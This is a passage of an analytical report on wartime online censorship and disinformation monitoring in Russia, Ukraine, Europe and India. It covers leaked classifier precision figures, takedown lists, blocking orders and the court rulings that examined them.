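The leak includes precision figures for the Center's software, based on how many automatic flags human checkers confirmed. An internal presentation gave them for January 2022:

| Content sought | Neural network | Keyword lists |
|---|---|---|
| Child abuse material | 79% | 34% |
| Drugs | 72% | 78% |
| Suicide | 60% | 50% |
| Right Sector, a Ukrainian nationalist group | 20% | 30% |
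| Islamic State | 14% | 27% |

The two columns are not directly comparable, because the keyword figures are for social networks and the neural network seems to have searched Yandex results. But both methods did worst on banned organisations. One likely reason is that news reports about Islamic State use the same names and words as its propaganda, whereas fewer innocent texts resemble advertisements for drugs.

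The presentation includes no figure for how well the software found war "fakes". A high figure would show only that it was good at finding departures from the official account.

### The 150,000 removals

The Agency published extracts from an internal report covering 24 February to 10 November 2022. According to The Agency, the authorities removed 150,000 social media posts in that period and found 169,000 "fakes" and 40,000 calls to protest. DFRLab gives 160,000 "fakes", but this is probably a slip, since it was summarising the same leak and cites The Agency's reporting. The report's dates span eight and a half months, though The Agency describes the period as nine and a half months and Meduza as ten.

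IStories separately reports that Roskomnadzor had blocked more than 125,000 items about the war by February 2023. Blocked pages stay online for anyone who can get round the block, so this figure does not count removals. The rights project Network Freedoms reports more than 600,000 web pages blocked in 2022, but its total covers every subject.

The report's figures do not show that the authorities removed 72 percent of the 209,000 "fakes" and protest calls the Center says it found. The 150,000 removals and the roughly 81,000 items still available on YouTube and Telegram add up to 231,000, so some categories must overlap or include other material. The Center complained that both platforms had refused some of its requests. The videos YouTube left up included reports of civilian deaths and of Russian soldiers killed or captured.

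Finding 169,000 "fakes" in 260 days, an average of 650 a day, did not require advanced AI. Meduza reports that individual employees logged between 100 and 300 a day, so in principle fewer than ten people could have produced the total. In 2022 the Center relied on keyword searches and a large staff, and employees still checked Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, TikTok and Telegram by hand.

Officials could also make a report hard to find without removing it. Meduza describes spreadsheets of terms to exclude from Yandex results. An employee asked whether this meant searches such as "Russian military atrocities in Bucha", and a colleague confirmed that it did. Yandex and its smaller rival Mail.ru suppressed more than 11,800 publications about Russian losses and attacks on civilians, according to Roskomnadzor's data. The Bell's *A regulator leak helps us understand how censorship works* reports that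 Yandex denies doing the regulator any favours, although the Center had used Yandex's search tools and its platform for labelling training data.

### The reports behind "foreign agent" labels

Russia designates people and organisations as "foreign agents" if it considers them to be under foreign influence. From October 2020, a department of the Center recommended candidates in regular reports, and Meduza counted 804 recommendations. The justice ministry added Meduza itself to the list two days after the Center recommended it. The Bell, Kholod and The Project also received the label after such reports.

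The Agency found dossiers on about 30 people and 20 news outlets. Each listed publications and social media accounts, and noted whether the subject had quoted "foreign agents" or been quoted by them. Under that criterion, suspicion can spread from one outlet to another through ordinary journalism. Two designated journalists and a lawyer told The Agency that the ministry presents these dossiers in court when people appeal. The Center also sent the police material on 182 "opinion leaders" and on various online communities.

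The timing does not prove that the reports caused the designations. A more senior official may have picked the target and asked the Center to supply reasons, as seems to have happened with The Project. Either way, a court that treats the dossier as independent evidence is relying on the agency that asked for the designation.

### AI and traffic filtering in 2026

Roskomnadzor's newest AI project filters internet traffic instead of individual posts. The regulator installs filtering equipment, known by its Russian initials TSPU, on operators' networks to inspect data and block banned services. It plans to add machine learning in 2026 at a cost of 2.27 billion rubles, according to www1.ru's *RKN to Force AI to Filter Internet Traffic* (2026). A subheading in that article gives the sum as $2.27 billion, about 80 times too much.

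Agencies of Ukraine, a party to the war, have publicised the plan widely. UNITED24 Media's *Russia to Launch AI-Powered Internet Censorship System in 2026* cites Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation for the budget, and the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *The kremlin Is Intensifying Digital Repression* (2026) gives it as $29.2 million. The figure is still reliable, because CyberInsider traces it to Roskomnadzor's plan, which *Forbes Russia* had seen.

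The blocking totals should be treated with more caution. The Ukrainian centre says that Russia blocked 1.29 million items in 2025, 60 percent more than in 2024, and that blocks on material about VPNs and other ways around censorship rose by 1,235 percent. Digital Watch's *AI traffic filtering raises risks for foreign crypto platforms in Russia* reports that more than a million websites and hundreds of VPNs have been blocked, which supports the first figure but not the growth rates. Ukraine's intelligence service also says the new filter will analyse text, images, video and audio. CyberInsider describes a narrower aim, detecting and blocking VPN traffic. That is more plausible, because encryption hides the content of most web traffic but often leaves clues about the type of connection.

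War coverage accounts for a small part of what Russia blocks. The Russian group Roskomsvoboda had counted just over 25,000 websites and links blocked for "war censorship" by August 2025, according to EUAA. But Russians use VPNs to reach those sites, so blocking one VPN can cut its users off from all of them. In July 2025 the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, acknowledged that the censorship was unprecedented and said the war justified it.

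The filters now cover nearly all Russian traffic, up from 80 percent in 2023, and the government plans to spend about 15 billion rubles expanding their capacity by 2030, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Continues Creation of Sovereign National Internet*. The Center, or a regional branch of Roskomnadzor, checks that providers use them. Mediazona (2026) examined nine court cases against providers. In most, inspectors had tested whether YouTube would open, and in two they had tried EUobserver, a Brussels-based news site.

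Filtering also leaves less of a record than the register does. *Internet censorship and freedom of religion or belief* describes religious websites that some Russians cannot open, possibly because of the filters. The public register does not list these sites, so their owners have no published decision to challenge.

### What the leak and the Strasbourg court changed

Hundreds of people and organisations learned from the leak that the Center had recommended them as "foreign agents", and outsiders obtained precision figures that no information request would have produced. The leak does not seem to have slowed the Center, which announced the launch of Oculus within a week of the first articles. Roskomnadzor did not answer the journalists' questions. The European Union imposed sanctions on Roskomnadzor in December 2022, before the outlets published their findings.

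On 8 March 2022 the European Court of Human Rights told Russia not to block or close the newspaper *Novaya Gazeta* while the paper's case was pending. Roskomnadzor blocked its websites that summer, and in September Russian courts suspended its publishing licence and ended the registration of its online edition.

In February 2025 the court ruled on more than 160 applications from news organisations and people prosecuted for opposing the war. It found that the authorities had "automatically classified any information contradicting official accounts" as fake news without trying to check it. The judges doubted that the laws were clear enough or served a legitimate aim, but decided the case on whether the measures were necessary. They concluded that the measures were part of a wider campaign to suppress dissent. They ruled on the prosecutions, takedown demands and closures, but did not examine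 the software.

In *Gritsevich and Others v. Russia* (2026), the European Court of Human Rights applied that ruling to a journalist whom a court had fined for writing on social media that he was "for peace". It also found that Russia had violated the rights of Twitter and Meta by fining them a total of 97.9 million rubles for leaving up posts about protests in support of Navalny. Roskomnadzor's demands had gone beyond the web addresses prosecutors had specified.

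According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Russia* (2026), the court found at least one violation in 153 of the 156 judgments on Russia it delivered in 2025, and 6,642 applications were still pending on 1 July 2026. But Russian law prevents the enforcement of such rulings, as the press freedom group RSF points out. The court can also judge only what Russia did before 16 September 2022, when it ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights, four months before Oculus went into service.

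## Ukraine and its European supporters, from 2022

Ukraine began looking for hostile posts while Russian troops were advancing on Kyiv, and it faced a real Russian disinformation campaign. In the week after the invasion, 75 Russian government accounts on Twitter, with 7.3 million followers, tweeted 1,157 times, mostly about Ukraine, according to the OECD. Russian operators also copied the website of the Polish newspaper *Gazeta Wyborcza* to spread false stories about the killings in Bucha.

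Ukrainian officials put speed first. Hybrid CoE (2024), a research centre on hybrid threats, drew lessons for the West from their work. It recommended overlapping monitoring systems, quick action and a tolerance for trial and error, and warned that "contemplation must not paralyze efforts to fight back". This is good advice for publishing rebuttals, because officials can correct a mistake the next day. It is riskier for removals, because someone who loses an account may never learn who made the mistake. The OECD cautioned that responses from the first months of the war were not necessarily a model for peacetime.

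### The Center for Countering Disinformation and its software

Ukraine set up its Center for Countering Disinformation in 2021, under the National Security and Defence Council. According to UnHerd, the center's stated aims are to counter propaganda and "destructive disinformation" and to prevent the "manipulation of public opinion". The last aim could cover a persuasive domestic critic as well as a Russian bot network.

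The Center and the Defence Ministry use software from Osavul, a Ukrainian company that provides it to the state for free. One of its programs looks for narratives in social media posts and public messaging groups. Another checks public accounts for signs of automation and coordination. Osavul's language models sort texts in five languages by topic, emotion and viewpoint, and an official at the Center said the company had trained them on real Russian operations. The Global Governance Institute's *How Ukraine uses AI to fight Russian information operations* (2024) names a second Ukrainian supplier, Mantis Analytics.

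Osavul's main example of success dates from November 2022, when Russian media claimed that NATO had infected Ukrainians with HIV and hepatitis through donated blood. The software detected the story early, the health ministry and the Center published a detailed rebuttal, and the story did not spread widely. Early warning is useful, and a false alarm does little harm if the only response is a rebuttal. But the company doesn't show that the story would have spread without the rebuttal. It also gives no precision, recall or false positive rate, so the accuracy of the tools in government use is unknown.

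From November 2025 to May 2026, the Ukrainian Security and Cooperation Centre used AI tools to follow discussion of recruitment, mobilisation and national unity. The group asks the public for donations, and its official status is unclear. It used keywords such as "draft dodger" and "betrayal" to collect 9.6 million mentions by 2.5 million authors. It worked with the Center, the security service and the interior ministry to submit about 200 channels and accounts for blocking.

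The group's published examples are strong. One Facebook page with more than 10 million views showed AI-generated videos of supposed Ukrainian soldiers. A Telegram channel posted a fabricated video of a protest against mobilisation in central Kyiv. The group's 200 submissions are also very few compared with 2.5 million authors, so it did not report everyone who complained.

Its measurements are less convincing. The group scored the tone of posts about mobilisation at minus 89 on a scale from minus 100 to plus 100, and presented such scores as evidence of how far "critical and manipulative narratives" dominated. Like the tone labels in Britain's Brandwatch tool, these scores do not separate honest complaints from hostile lies. The group says that Russian campaigns now rarely rely on outright falsehoods and instead exaggerate real problems, including legitimate criticism. If so, checking whether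 a post is true will not show whether a citizen or a propagandist wrote it, and analysts need evidence about who runs the account. The group has not published that evidence for the 200 submissions, or an error rate.

This is harder to call mission creep than the invented case of the ministry that started searching for complaints about conscription offices, though it looks similar. The Center's remit was broad from the start, and the group says Russia has shifted since 2024 towards undermining Ukraine from within.

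### The July 2022 list of foreign speakers

On 14 July 2022 the Center published a list of foreigners titled "Speakers who promote narratives consonant with Russian propaganda". It named 72 people, 28 of them American citizens, according to CNSNews. They included Senator Rand Paul, the former congresswoman Tulsi Gabbard, the political scientist John Mearsheimer and the journalist Glenn Greenwald. Under each name the Center gave the person's occupation and supposed pro-Russian narratives. It did not say what consequences, if any, would follow.

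The Center's acting head, Andrii Shapovalov, later explained the criteria in a letter to UnHerd (2022). He wrote that the people listed had systematically repeated narratives that resonated with Russian propaganda over a long time, and had been "actively used by the Kremlin media". He named eight such narratives. One was the false claim that the Bucha massacre was fake. Another was that sanctions against Russia were not working, a judgement that mainstream newspapers were debating that summer. He also included the contested interpretations that NATO had provoked Putin and that the war was a proxy conflict.

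Edward Luttwak, a military analyst, was on the list for suggesting referendums in the Donetsk and Luhansk regions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Ukraine labels Americans for ‘Russian propaganda’ on blacklist*. His suggestion was a proposal, which people can oppose but cannot fact-check. The criterion about Kremlin media is also flawed because it lets editors in Moscow partly decide who qualifies. The European Union's EUvsDisinfo database had made a similar mistake when it listed Dutch articles whose message resembled Russia's.

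Nothing in Shapovalov's explanation suggests that software chose the names. He said that the list was for Ukrainian citizens, that the Center updated it constantly, and that it named more than 100 people. But the Center had already removed the list from its website by early September without explanation, after foreign press coverage that may have been the reason. No court or parliament is known to have intervened.

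### The security service's account lists

In the first weeks of the war, the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) compiled lists of accounts that it said were spreading Russian disinformation and sent them to the FBI. The FBI's agent in Kyiv, Aleksandr Kobzanets, forwarded the lists to American platforms. *The FBI's Collaboration with a Compromised Ukrainian Intelligence Agency* (2023), a House Judiciary Committee staff report, made the emails public. It was based on documents that the committee had subpoenaed from Meta and Google's parent company.

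| Date in 2022 | Platform | What the FBI forwarded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Facebook | A spreadsheet of 5,165 accounts |
| 1 March | Instagram | A spreadsheet of 15,865 posts, stories and videos |
| 2 March | Instagram | A list that included a US State Department account |
| 14 March | Facebook and Instagram | Lists that included critics of the SBU's leaders |
| 27 March | Twitter | A list that included American and Canadian journalists |
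| 11 May | Facebook | Groups accused of promoting "disunity" in Ukraine |

These are only some of the requests. In March alone, Kobzanets sent at least ten to the same Meta employee.

It is unknown whether software compiled the lists, as the committee does not say how the SBU made the spreadsheets. The Facebook spreadsheet gave each post's text and engagement figures, and the author's name, gender and location. It also listed each post's tone as positive, neutral or negative and had a field for "aggression". Commercial monitoring tools export data in a similar form. Judging by their names, the files seem to cover only 23 to 28 February, and collecting about 21,000 entries in that time would have been hard without software. But analysts could have picked the entries from a larger collection.

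Most of the Facebook entries the committee describes came from Russia and Belarus, but the SBU had labelled some accounts "USA". The committee checked these against public records and other websites and found that many belonged to real people, including a photographer in New York, a manager of a moving company in South Carolina, a musician in Minnesota, a professor in California and a children's author in Washington state. The committee does not say how many such accounts there were, so nobody can calculate an error rate from its report.

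Several of the flagged posts supported Ukraine. A user in California wrote in Russian about relatives trapped in the war and added the hashtag #stopputin. Another shared a petition and said they were ashamed of Putin. A third mocked an official from the Russian region of Tuva for claiming that Ukraine's government was made up of Nazis. Keyword software could easily have flagged that reply, but these posts were false positives regardless of how they were flagged.

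The SBU put @usaporusski on a list of accounts that supposedly promoted war and justified Russian war crimes. The account was the US State Department's verified Russian-language outlet, as anyone who opened the page could have seen.

The entries about the SBU's leaders are a different problem, because they go beyond the stated purpose of stopping Russian disinformation. On 14 March the service asked for action against accounts that were "discrediting the SBU leadership" and "promoting the shift of legitimate power". Some may have belonged to Russian operators, who had reason to attack the service, but the stated ground was criticism of officials. Four months later President Volodymyr Zelensky removed the head of the SBU, citing the number of its staff suspected of treason, so the leadership had deserved some scrutiny.

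In an April 2023 interview with the journalist Lee Fang, the SBU's head of cyber security, Illia Vitiuk, described how he told true from fake: "Everything that is against our country, consider it a fake, even if it’s not." Fang published his account as *How The FBI Helps Ukrainian Intelligence Hunt ‘Disinformation’ On Social Media*. Vitiuk's rule would cover accurate criticism of Ukraine, but it doesn't explain why the SBU flagged posts that supported the country.

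### How the platforms responded

Twitter checked the SBU's list. Yoel Roth, who had also rejected the Global Engagement Center's list of 5,500 accounts, told Kobzanets that the SBU's list included a few American and Canadian journalists. He asked for more information, but Kobzanets replied that more was unlikely to come. According to Poulson's *British government funded a plan for international censorship of critiques of NATO*, one of the journalists was Aaron Maté, a Canadian critic of Western policy on Ukraine.

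The Meta employee forwarded the lists to "the right team" and wanted to set up a round-the-clock channel for the SBU's emergency requests, because Meta could not accept email from the SBU's domain. On 9 March another FBI agent asked whether Meta had taken down the accounts or needed "some legal process from us". The committee could not establish how many accounts Meta removed. Several of the American accounts were still active in 2023, but the flagged posts were no longer accessible. Either Meta or the users may have deleted them. Meta apparently left the State Department account alone, according to Treene and Lyngaas in *New House Judiciary report claims FBI worked with Ukrainian agency*.

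Google received about 30 emergency requests from the SBU on 11 March. In one, an SBU officer asked the company to block several YouTube channels and hand over their owners' registration details. An error in such a request could silence a person and reveal their identity to an intelligence service. Many of the channels the FBI forwarded to Google had disappeared by the time of the report, but the committee does not say who removed them or whether they belonged to Russian propagandists.

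The FBI was the obvious agency to check the list. Kobzanets told Google that he could "vet the name/agency" behind a request, which would confirm that the request came from Ukraine. The emails don't show that he or a colleague checked the accounts on the list. Twitter had a reason to be suspicious of the list, but an American company that received it from the FBI could reasonably assume that somebody had checked it for Americans' accounts.

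### Reading a partisan report

The committee had a Republican majority, and its chairman, Jim Jordan, had spent months accusing the Biden administration of censorship. The committee released the report two days before the FBI's director was due to testify. The staff quoted only some of the documents they had obtained and had few of Meta's internal messages.

Some of the committee's conclusions go beyond what the emails show. It wrote that the FBI had "in some cases, directed" platforms to censor Americans. Treene and Lyngaas point out that in the messages the committee cites, the agents passed on the SBU's requests and asked the companies to review the accounts and take whatever action they considered appropriate. The question about "legal process" was more forceful because it came from a police agency, but it was still a question. The committee also called the FBI's conduct unconstitutional.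 No court has decided that, and in *Murthy v. Missouri* a year later, the Supreme Court did not rule on when such requests become coercion.

The staff devoted several pages to Russian infiltration of the SBU and suggested that it might explain the lists. The infiltration was real, but the staff produced no evidence that an infiltrator had chosen any account. A rushed keyword search would explain equally well why the lists included a musician in Minnesota.

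The central facts hold despite these objections. The committee quoted the emails and described the spreadsheets in detail, and Roth had noticed the same kind of error at the time. The report had less effect than its language suggested. Three months before it was published, Kobzanets and Vitiuk had appeared together at a conference in San Francisco, where Vitiuk called the FBI the SBU's "top partner". The House Judiciary Committee said its investigation was continuing.

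### Journalists and accusations of helping Russia

Vitiuk lost his job over the treatment of a journalist, not over the lists. In April 2024 the investigative outlet Slidstvo.Info reported that an SBU officer might have arranged for recruitment officials to serve a draft notice on its reporter Yevhenii Shulhat, who had investigated Vitiuk's property. The SBU suspended Vitiuk within days and Zelensky dismissed him on 1 May, according to the Institute of Mass Information, a Ukrainian press freedom group. Anti-corruption investigators later named Vitiuk as a suspect. Censor.NET's *Suspicion against General Vitiuk is revenge by NABU and SAPO* reported that the SBU called this revenge for its arrests of the investigators' staff.

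Less official sources have also accused people of serving Russia. Myrotvorets, a website that volunteers launched in 2014, publishes a database of supposed enemies of Ukraine. Sukhov (2026) reports in *The controversial Ukrainian website deciding who counts as an enemy of state* that the database lists real collaborators and war criminals alongside pro-Ukrainian journalists and politicians, some of whom later received threats. The site has published no method that would let anyone check an entry. Critics accused it of links with the previous president's administration, and Zelensky's administration denies having any. Mykyta Poturaiev, a member of Zelensky's party who chairs the parliamentary committee on information policy, called it "not a verified source".

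In November 2026 Myrotvorets added seven Italian members of the European Parliament to its list, and Italy's prime minister protested. The site then removed an older entry for Matteo Salvini, Italy's deputy prime minister, but kept the seven. A journalist with no government to protest for them is much less likely to be removed.

The same month, prosecutors named Iuliia Mendel, a former journalist and Zelensky's former press secretary, as a suspect in a treason case. They also suspect her of justifying Russian aggression. The allegations rest partly on her social media statements, according to Meduza's *Ukraine names Iuliia Mendel, Zelensky’s former press secretary, as a treason suspect* (2026). Vivdych (2026) reported in *She once spoke for Zelenskyy. Now Ukraine suspects her of treason* that prosecutors said Russian state media had used her words, and that Mendel replied that Zelensky had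 proved her right. Usefulness to Russian television had been one criterion for the Center's 2022 list. It is weak evidence of treason on its own, since a speaker cannot control who quotes her. Prosecutors may have other evidence, and a court has yet to test it. There is no sign that monitoring software led them to her.

Pressure on the news site Ukrainska Pravda shows another way to discredit reporters. In late November 2026, its editor said that cars had followed its journalists while they investigated Davyd Arakhamia, the ruling party's leader in parliament. The newsroom linked the cars to the SBU. The Ukrainian outlet Texty reported that more than 30 organisations had asked the SBU to explain. The Committee to Protect Journalists called for an independent inquiry in *Ukrainian authorities must investigate reported surveillance of Ukrainska Pravda journalists* (2026). Arakhamia denied any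 role (Zoria, 2026, *The Ukrainian ruling party's floor leader denies a role*).

Telegram channels attacked Ukrainska Pravda. Analysts from the volunteer project KiberBoroshno found that 57 percent of posts about the outlet were negative in November, up from 12 percent in October, according to NV's *Coordinated Telegram campaign against Ukrainska Pravda generates nearly 55 million views*. One network of 35 channels, reportedly linked to the authorities, accounted for more than half of the views. The six main accusations mostly concerned the outlet's owner, its taxes and its supposed closeness to anti-corruption agencies, and none was that it served Russia. The Kyiv Independent has described earlier campaigns of this kind, often supported by anonymous pro-government channels.

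KiberBoroshno found the pattern by counting posts and reposts, as software for detecting coordination does. A state unit with such software could find a domestic campaign against journalists as easily as a Russian one. The unit would then have to decide whether to expose supporters of the government that funds it.

Ukraine still allows far more criticism than Russia does. *Between Freedom and Censorship*, a report by the Swedish research centre SCEEUS, found that the state controls the main wartime television news but that other journalism "remained largely free". The reporters in these cases could publish their complaints in Ukraine.

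### A British-funded definition of disinformation

Ukraine's supporters also used the word "disinformation" too broadly. In 2023 Jack Poulson, a critic of Western intelligence agencies, published a leaked 130-page report by a research network that the British government funded. The Ukrainian company LetsData led the collection of social media data, and think tanks in ten Eastern European regions each analysed about 50 items a week from sources they had chosen as pro-Russian.

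According to Poulson, the network counted some content "based on verifiable information" as disinformation if it used emotive language. It also counted unattributed information that fitted existing pro-Kremlin narratives, and it recommended coordinated pressure on social media companies. Poulson calls the recommendation a plan for international censorship, which is too strong because no government is shown to have adopted it.

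### The European ban and the Slovak and Czech blocks

European governments also acted against Russian state media and local websites in the first days of the invasion. People rather than software chose these targets, so the decisions show how well legal checks work under pressure when errors can't be attributed to a classifier.

| Measure | Legal basis | Reasons made public | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
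| EU ban on RT and Sputnik | Sanctions regulation | General reasons in the regulation, examples in court | Renewed repeatedly |
| Slovak website blocks | Emergency change to the cyber security law | No detailed reasons for each site | Power lapsed in September 2022 |
| Czech website blocks | No specific law, only official requests | No detailed reasons for each site | Registry's block lasted about three months |

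On 1 March 2022, the Council of the European Union, where national governments decide on sanctions, banned companies in the EU from broadcasting RT and Sputnik or helping to distribute them, including online. The Council argued that the Russian state controlled both outlets and used them to support the invasion. It therefore did not have to prove that each programme was false, and the ban also covered any accurate ones.

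RT France challenged the ban within days. It argued that the Council had no power to ban a broadcaster, had not heard its side first, and had violated its freedom of expression. The General Court, the EU's lower court, rejected the case on 27 July 2022, less than five months after the ban began. The judges accepted that the invasion made the matter too urgent for a prior hearing. They examined specific RT France broadcasts that the Council had submitted and found enough evidence that the channel had supported the attack. They also thought that milder measures, such as a warning banner, would not have worked as well.

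The court reasoned in part that the ban was temporary and reversible. The Council has since extended it repeatedly and added more Russian outlets. Under its own terms, the ban ends only when Russia stops both its aggression and its propaganda against the EU. Regular renewal makes governments take responsibility for the ban, but it is a weak limit when ending the ban depends on what Russia does.

Within two days of the invasion, Slovakia's parliament changed the law to let the National Security Authority, which is responsible for cyber security, order the blocking of websites with harmful content, including serious disinformation. The authority blocked Hlavné správy, a popular site with a pro-Russian slant, and then three others. Because it did not publish detailed reasons, readers could not tell whether it had found Russian direction, false reports or only sympathy for the Kremlin. The power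 was due to expire at the end of June, but parliament extended it to the end of September and then let it lapse.

The Czech government had no such law. On 25 February it called for action against disinformation, and CZ.NIC, the private association that manages Czech web addresses, disabled eight sites the same day. A military intelligence unit also asked internet providers to block a list of sites. CZ.NIC restored the addresses in May by its own decision, without a court order. Two Czech organisations went to court over the state's role. Like the American and Israeli plaintiffs, they had difficulty because officials had made requests rather than issued formal orders.

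## Blocking and arrests in the wars of 2025 and 2026: India, Pakistan and the Gulf

When India fought Pakistan for four days in May 2025, it already had a law for ordering blocks, unlike the Czech government, which had no such law in 2022 and had to ask for them. Section 69A of India's Information Technology Act allows the central government to order platforms and internet providers to block content on grounds such as national security and public order. Those who refuse can face up to seven years in prison, according to JURIST's *Press freedom group urges transparency*. Normally, a committee of senior officials considers a request and the platform can respond before any block. In an emergency, the government can block first and hold the hearing afterwards.

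The fighting between India and Pakistan followed an attack on tourists in Indian-administered Kashmir in April 2025. On 8 May, X said it had been ordered to block more than 8,000 accounts in India, including some belonging to international news organisations. Indian readers also lost access to the accounts of The Kashmiriyat and Free Press Kashmir, which report from Kashmir, and of Maktoob Media, which covers human rights and India's minorities. In *The Wire's website, 8,000 X accounts blocked in India* (2025), the Committee to Protect Journalists condemned the wider censorship.

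An official at the information technology ministry later said the operation was a response to a Pakistani campaign "full of lies and misinformation". That might explain blocking a Pakistani propaganda account, but not the accounts of Kashmiri newsrooms. The German broadcaster DW reported that, according to X, the government had in most cases not specified which posts broke the law. The company disagreed with the orders but withheld the accounts inside India. A day later, Indian users could no longer open the X account that had disclosed the orders, according to Storyboard18's *X's Global Affairs account withheld in India* (2025).

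Nobody can calculate an error rate for orders that name accounts but not posts, because there is no specific claim to check. Neither X nor the government explained how officials chose the 8,000 accounts, and neither mentioned software. The orders are therefore evidence about India's blocking powers but can't be used to judge the accuracy of any classifier.

### The block on The Wire

Early on 9 May, Indian internet providers blocked the whole website of The Wire, an independent news outlet that often criticises the government. Yachmeneva (2025), in *India blocked The Wire amid military conflict with Pakistan*, found the block on at least five networks. The Wire had received no warning. In a note to readers, it wrote that the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting told its editors at 9:41 that evening that the reason was a single story. The story described CNN's coverage of Pakistan's claim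 to have shot down an Indian Rafale fighter.

The editors removed the story under protest because the government would not otherwise unblock the site. Access returned by the next day. The government said it could not block a single page on an encrypted website, according to South First's *'The Wire' unblocked in India after website takes down a story* (2025). That is technically sound, since encryption hides from an internet provider which page a reader opens. But the ministry could have contacted the editors before the block instead of at the end of the day. The editors would still have objected, but the dispute would have been over one page instead of the whole site.

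CNN's original story remained available in India throughout, as The Wire pointed out, so the block did little to keep the claim from Indian readers. At the end of May, India's chief of defence staff acknowledged that the country had lost aircraft in the fighting, but he did not say how many or confirm that any was a Rafale. The Wire had reported a claim that was still disputed, much as the Dutch outlets in the European Union's database had quoted people without endorsing them.

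### Reuters disappears in July

The May orders might have caused another mistake almost two months later. In early July 2025, X withheld the accounts of Reuters, the Turkish broadcaster TRT World and the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* in India. X said the government had ordered it to block 2,355 accounts. The government denied issuing any new order against Reuters and said X had restricted the accounts unintentionally under an earlier directive, according to CPJ's *X accuses India of press censorship after it blocks news outlets' accounts*. JURIST reported that an official at the information technology ministry claimed the block was a mistaken, delayed response to an order from the May conflict.

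X restored the Reuters accounts the following day. The government blamed X for taking 21 hours to do so after officials had asked. Outsiders cannot tell which version is right without seeing the orders, but neither reflects well on the procedure. If X is right, officials ordered a block on one of the world's largest news agencies and then denied it. If the government is right, an emergency list that included Reuters could still take effect long after the ceasefire, which an expiry date on each wartime order would have prevented.

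### What Sahyog automates

India also has a faster channel for removing posts, a web portal called Sahyog that the home ministry introduced in October 2024. Central ministries, state governments and police forces use it to send removal notices to platforms. It relies on a different provision, Section 79(3)(b), under which a platform that ignores a notice about unlawful content can lose its "safe harbour", the legal protection from liability for what its users post.

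The government has not published the portal's manuals, but The Wire obtained two of them. The Wire's *Bulk Upload of URLs, Speedy FIRs* (2026) describes the version for officials. An official picks a platform from a menu and enters the address of a post or page, or uploads many addresses at once. The official then selects one or more reasons for considering the material unlawful and can attach evidence, though this is optional.

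The Wire's *Inside Sahyog Manual* (2026) describes what happens after officials issue a notice. A notice to a social media company goes to it directly, while one meant for internet providers passes through the telecommunications department. The company can comply, ask for more information or explain why it cannot comply, and the authorised officer decides whether to accept the explanation. If the company does not respond within 36 hours, the portal's procedure calls for a notice demanding its reasons. Twelve hours later, officials can upload a first information report, the document with which Indian police open a criminal investigation. A dashboard shows officials which notices are pending.

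Sahyog thus automates the sending and tracking of notices. Neither manual describes the portal searching for posts or scoring them, so an official has to find the content some other way. That could involve separate monitoring software, but the manuals provide no evidence of it.

The person who wrote the post has no role in the process. The manuals list government bodies and companies as "stakeholders", but not authors, and provide for no independent review before removal. Officials can report material ranging from child sexual abuse and fraud to "misinformation and disinformation". Some of these categories have fairly clear legal definitions, but misinformation does not, so an official can use the same form to report a phishing site and a disputed account of a battle.

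In 2026 India joined the countries where Facebook and Instagram can restrict content automatically and at scale in response to local law, according to a company source cited by *The Hindu* and reported in The Wire's *India Now Among Countries Where Facebook, Instagram Can Automatically Restrict Content*. When Meta later agrees that a removal was unlawful, it asks the government for an unblocking order instead of restoring the post itself. One official's mistake can therefore take down a post that nobody at Meta has read, and the person who posted it then depends on the government to correct the mistake. X reportedly refuses police notices when it considers the content lawful.

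Companies were eager to comply before the portal existed. Pranesh Prakash, who co-founded an Indian research group called the Centre for Internet and Society, recalled that its 2012 study found that companies removed almost anything that someone complained about. According to a parliamentary panel cited on ThePrint's *Sahyog portal* page, no platform has lost its safe harbour over delayed compliance. Meta may be overestimating the risk of losing it, but it also has many employees and users in India, which gives it other reasons to avoid a dispute with the police.

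### From security notices to a chief minister's reputation

Published counts of the notices vary widely because they measure different things.

| Origin of the figure | Period | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information request by SFLC.in, a digital rights group | 2024 to 2025 | Requests through Sahyog | 179 |
| Information request reported by the *Indian Express* | October 2024 to October 2025 | Blocking orders to 19 platforms | More than 2,300 |
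| Home ministry annual report | To 31 March 2025 | Items blocked under Section 79(3)(b) | 111,185 |

One order can contain many addresses, and the home ministry's total may include notices sent outside the portal. The smallest figure also looks incomplete, because SFLC.in's breakdown includes Telegram, YouTube and Apple but no Meta service, while the *Indian Express* found orders to Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. None of the counts shows how many notices concerned the war or how many were mistaken.

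On 1 April 2026, police in the Indian state of Goa sent a one-page complaint about an Instagram account with more than 150,000 followers. The complaint accused the account of "defaming" prominent people such as the state's chief minister, but cited no posts. Meta's users in India can no longer see the account. Defamation may be unlawful, but a court would normally have to examine the words in question.

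That February, Instagram blocked The Wire's account for about two hours after the government objected to a 52-second satirical cartoon about a deadlock in parliament. The journalist Anna M.M. Vetticad also received notice of an order against her post, which asked why the ruling party considered a peaceful protest a "national shame". The order cited Section 69A, the provision with the stronger safeguards, and it is unclear whether it came through Sahyog. This older procedure evidently does not prevent orders against ordinary political argument either.

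Singh (2026) reported in *'Bid to eliminate the messenger'* that by August officials were using Section 79(3)(b) against posts by journalists, political parties and activists. This is hard to call mission creep because the Sahyog portal's stated purpose, a "clean and safe cyber space", excludes almost nothing. But the home ministry presented Sahyog as a way to act against unlawful content, and a question about a party's choice of words is not obviously unlawful.

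### Who decides what is false: the Bombay ruling

India had already tried to give officials a more direct role in deciding what was true. In April 2023 the information technology ministry changed its rules for platforms to provide for a Fact Check Unit run by the central government. The unit would identify posts about the government's business as "fake or false or misleading", and a platform that left such a post up would risk losing its safe harbour. The political satirist Kunal Kamra and press organisations challenged the rule in the Bombay High Court.

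Two judges disagreed about the rule in January 2024. Justice Gautam Patel found that it made the government the judge in its own cause, because a ministry accused of something could have its own unit declare the accusation false. He also saw no good reason to give the central government more protection against false statements than ordinary people and companies had. Justice Neela Gokhale would have kept the rule. She reasoned that a unit was not biased merely because the government appointed its members, and that the rule was aimed at people who knowingly spread falsehoods. Anyone who disagreed with the unit could still go to court.

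A third judge, Atul Chandurkar, broke the tie that September by agreeing with Patel, and the court struck the rule down, according to ThePrint's *Fact-checking* page. Chandurkar found the words "fake", "false" and "misleading" too vague without a definition. He held that the constitution lists the grounds on which the state may restrict speech, that falsity alone is not one of them, and that the right to free expression does not require the state to ensure that citizens receive only information it has found to be true. He also thought platforms were likely to remove lawful posts to protect themselves, which would discourage people from writing them.

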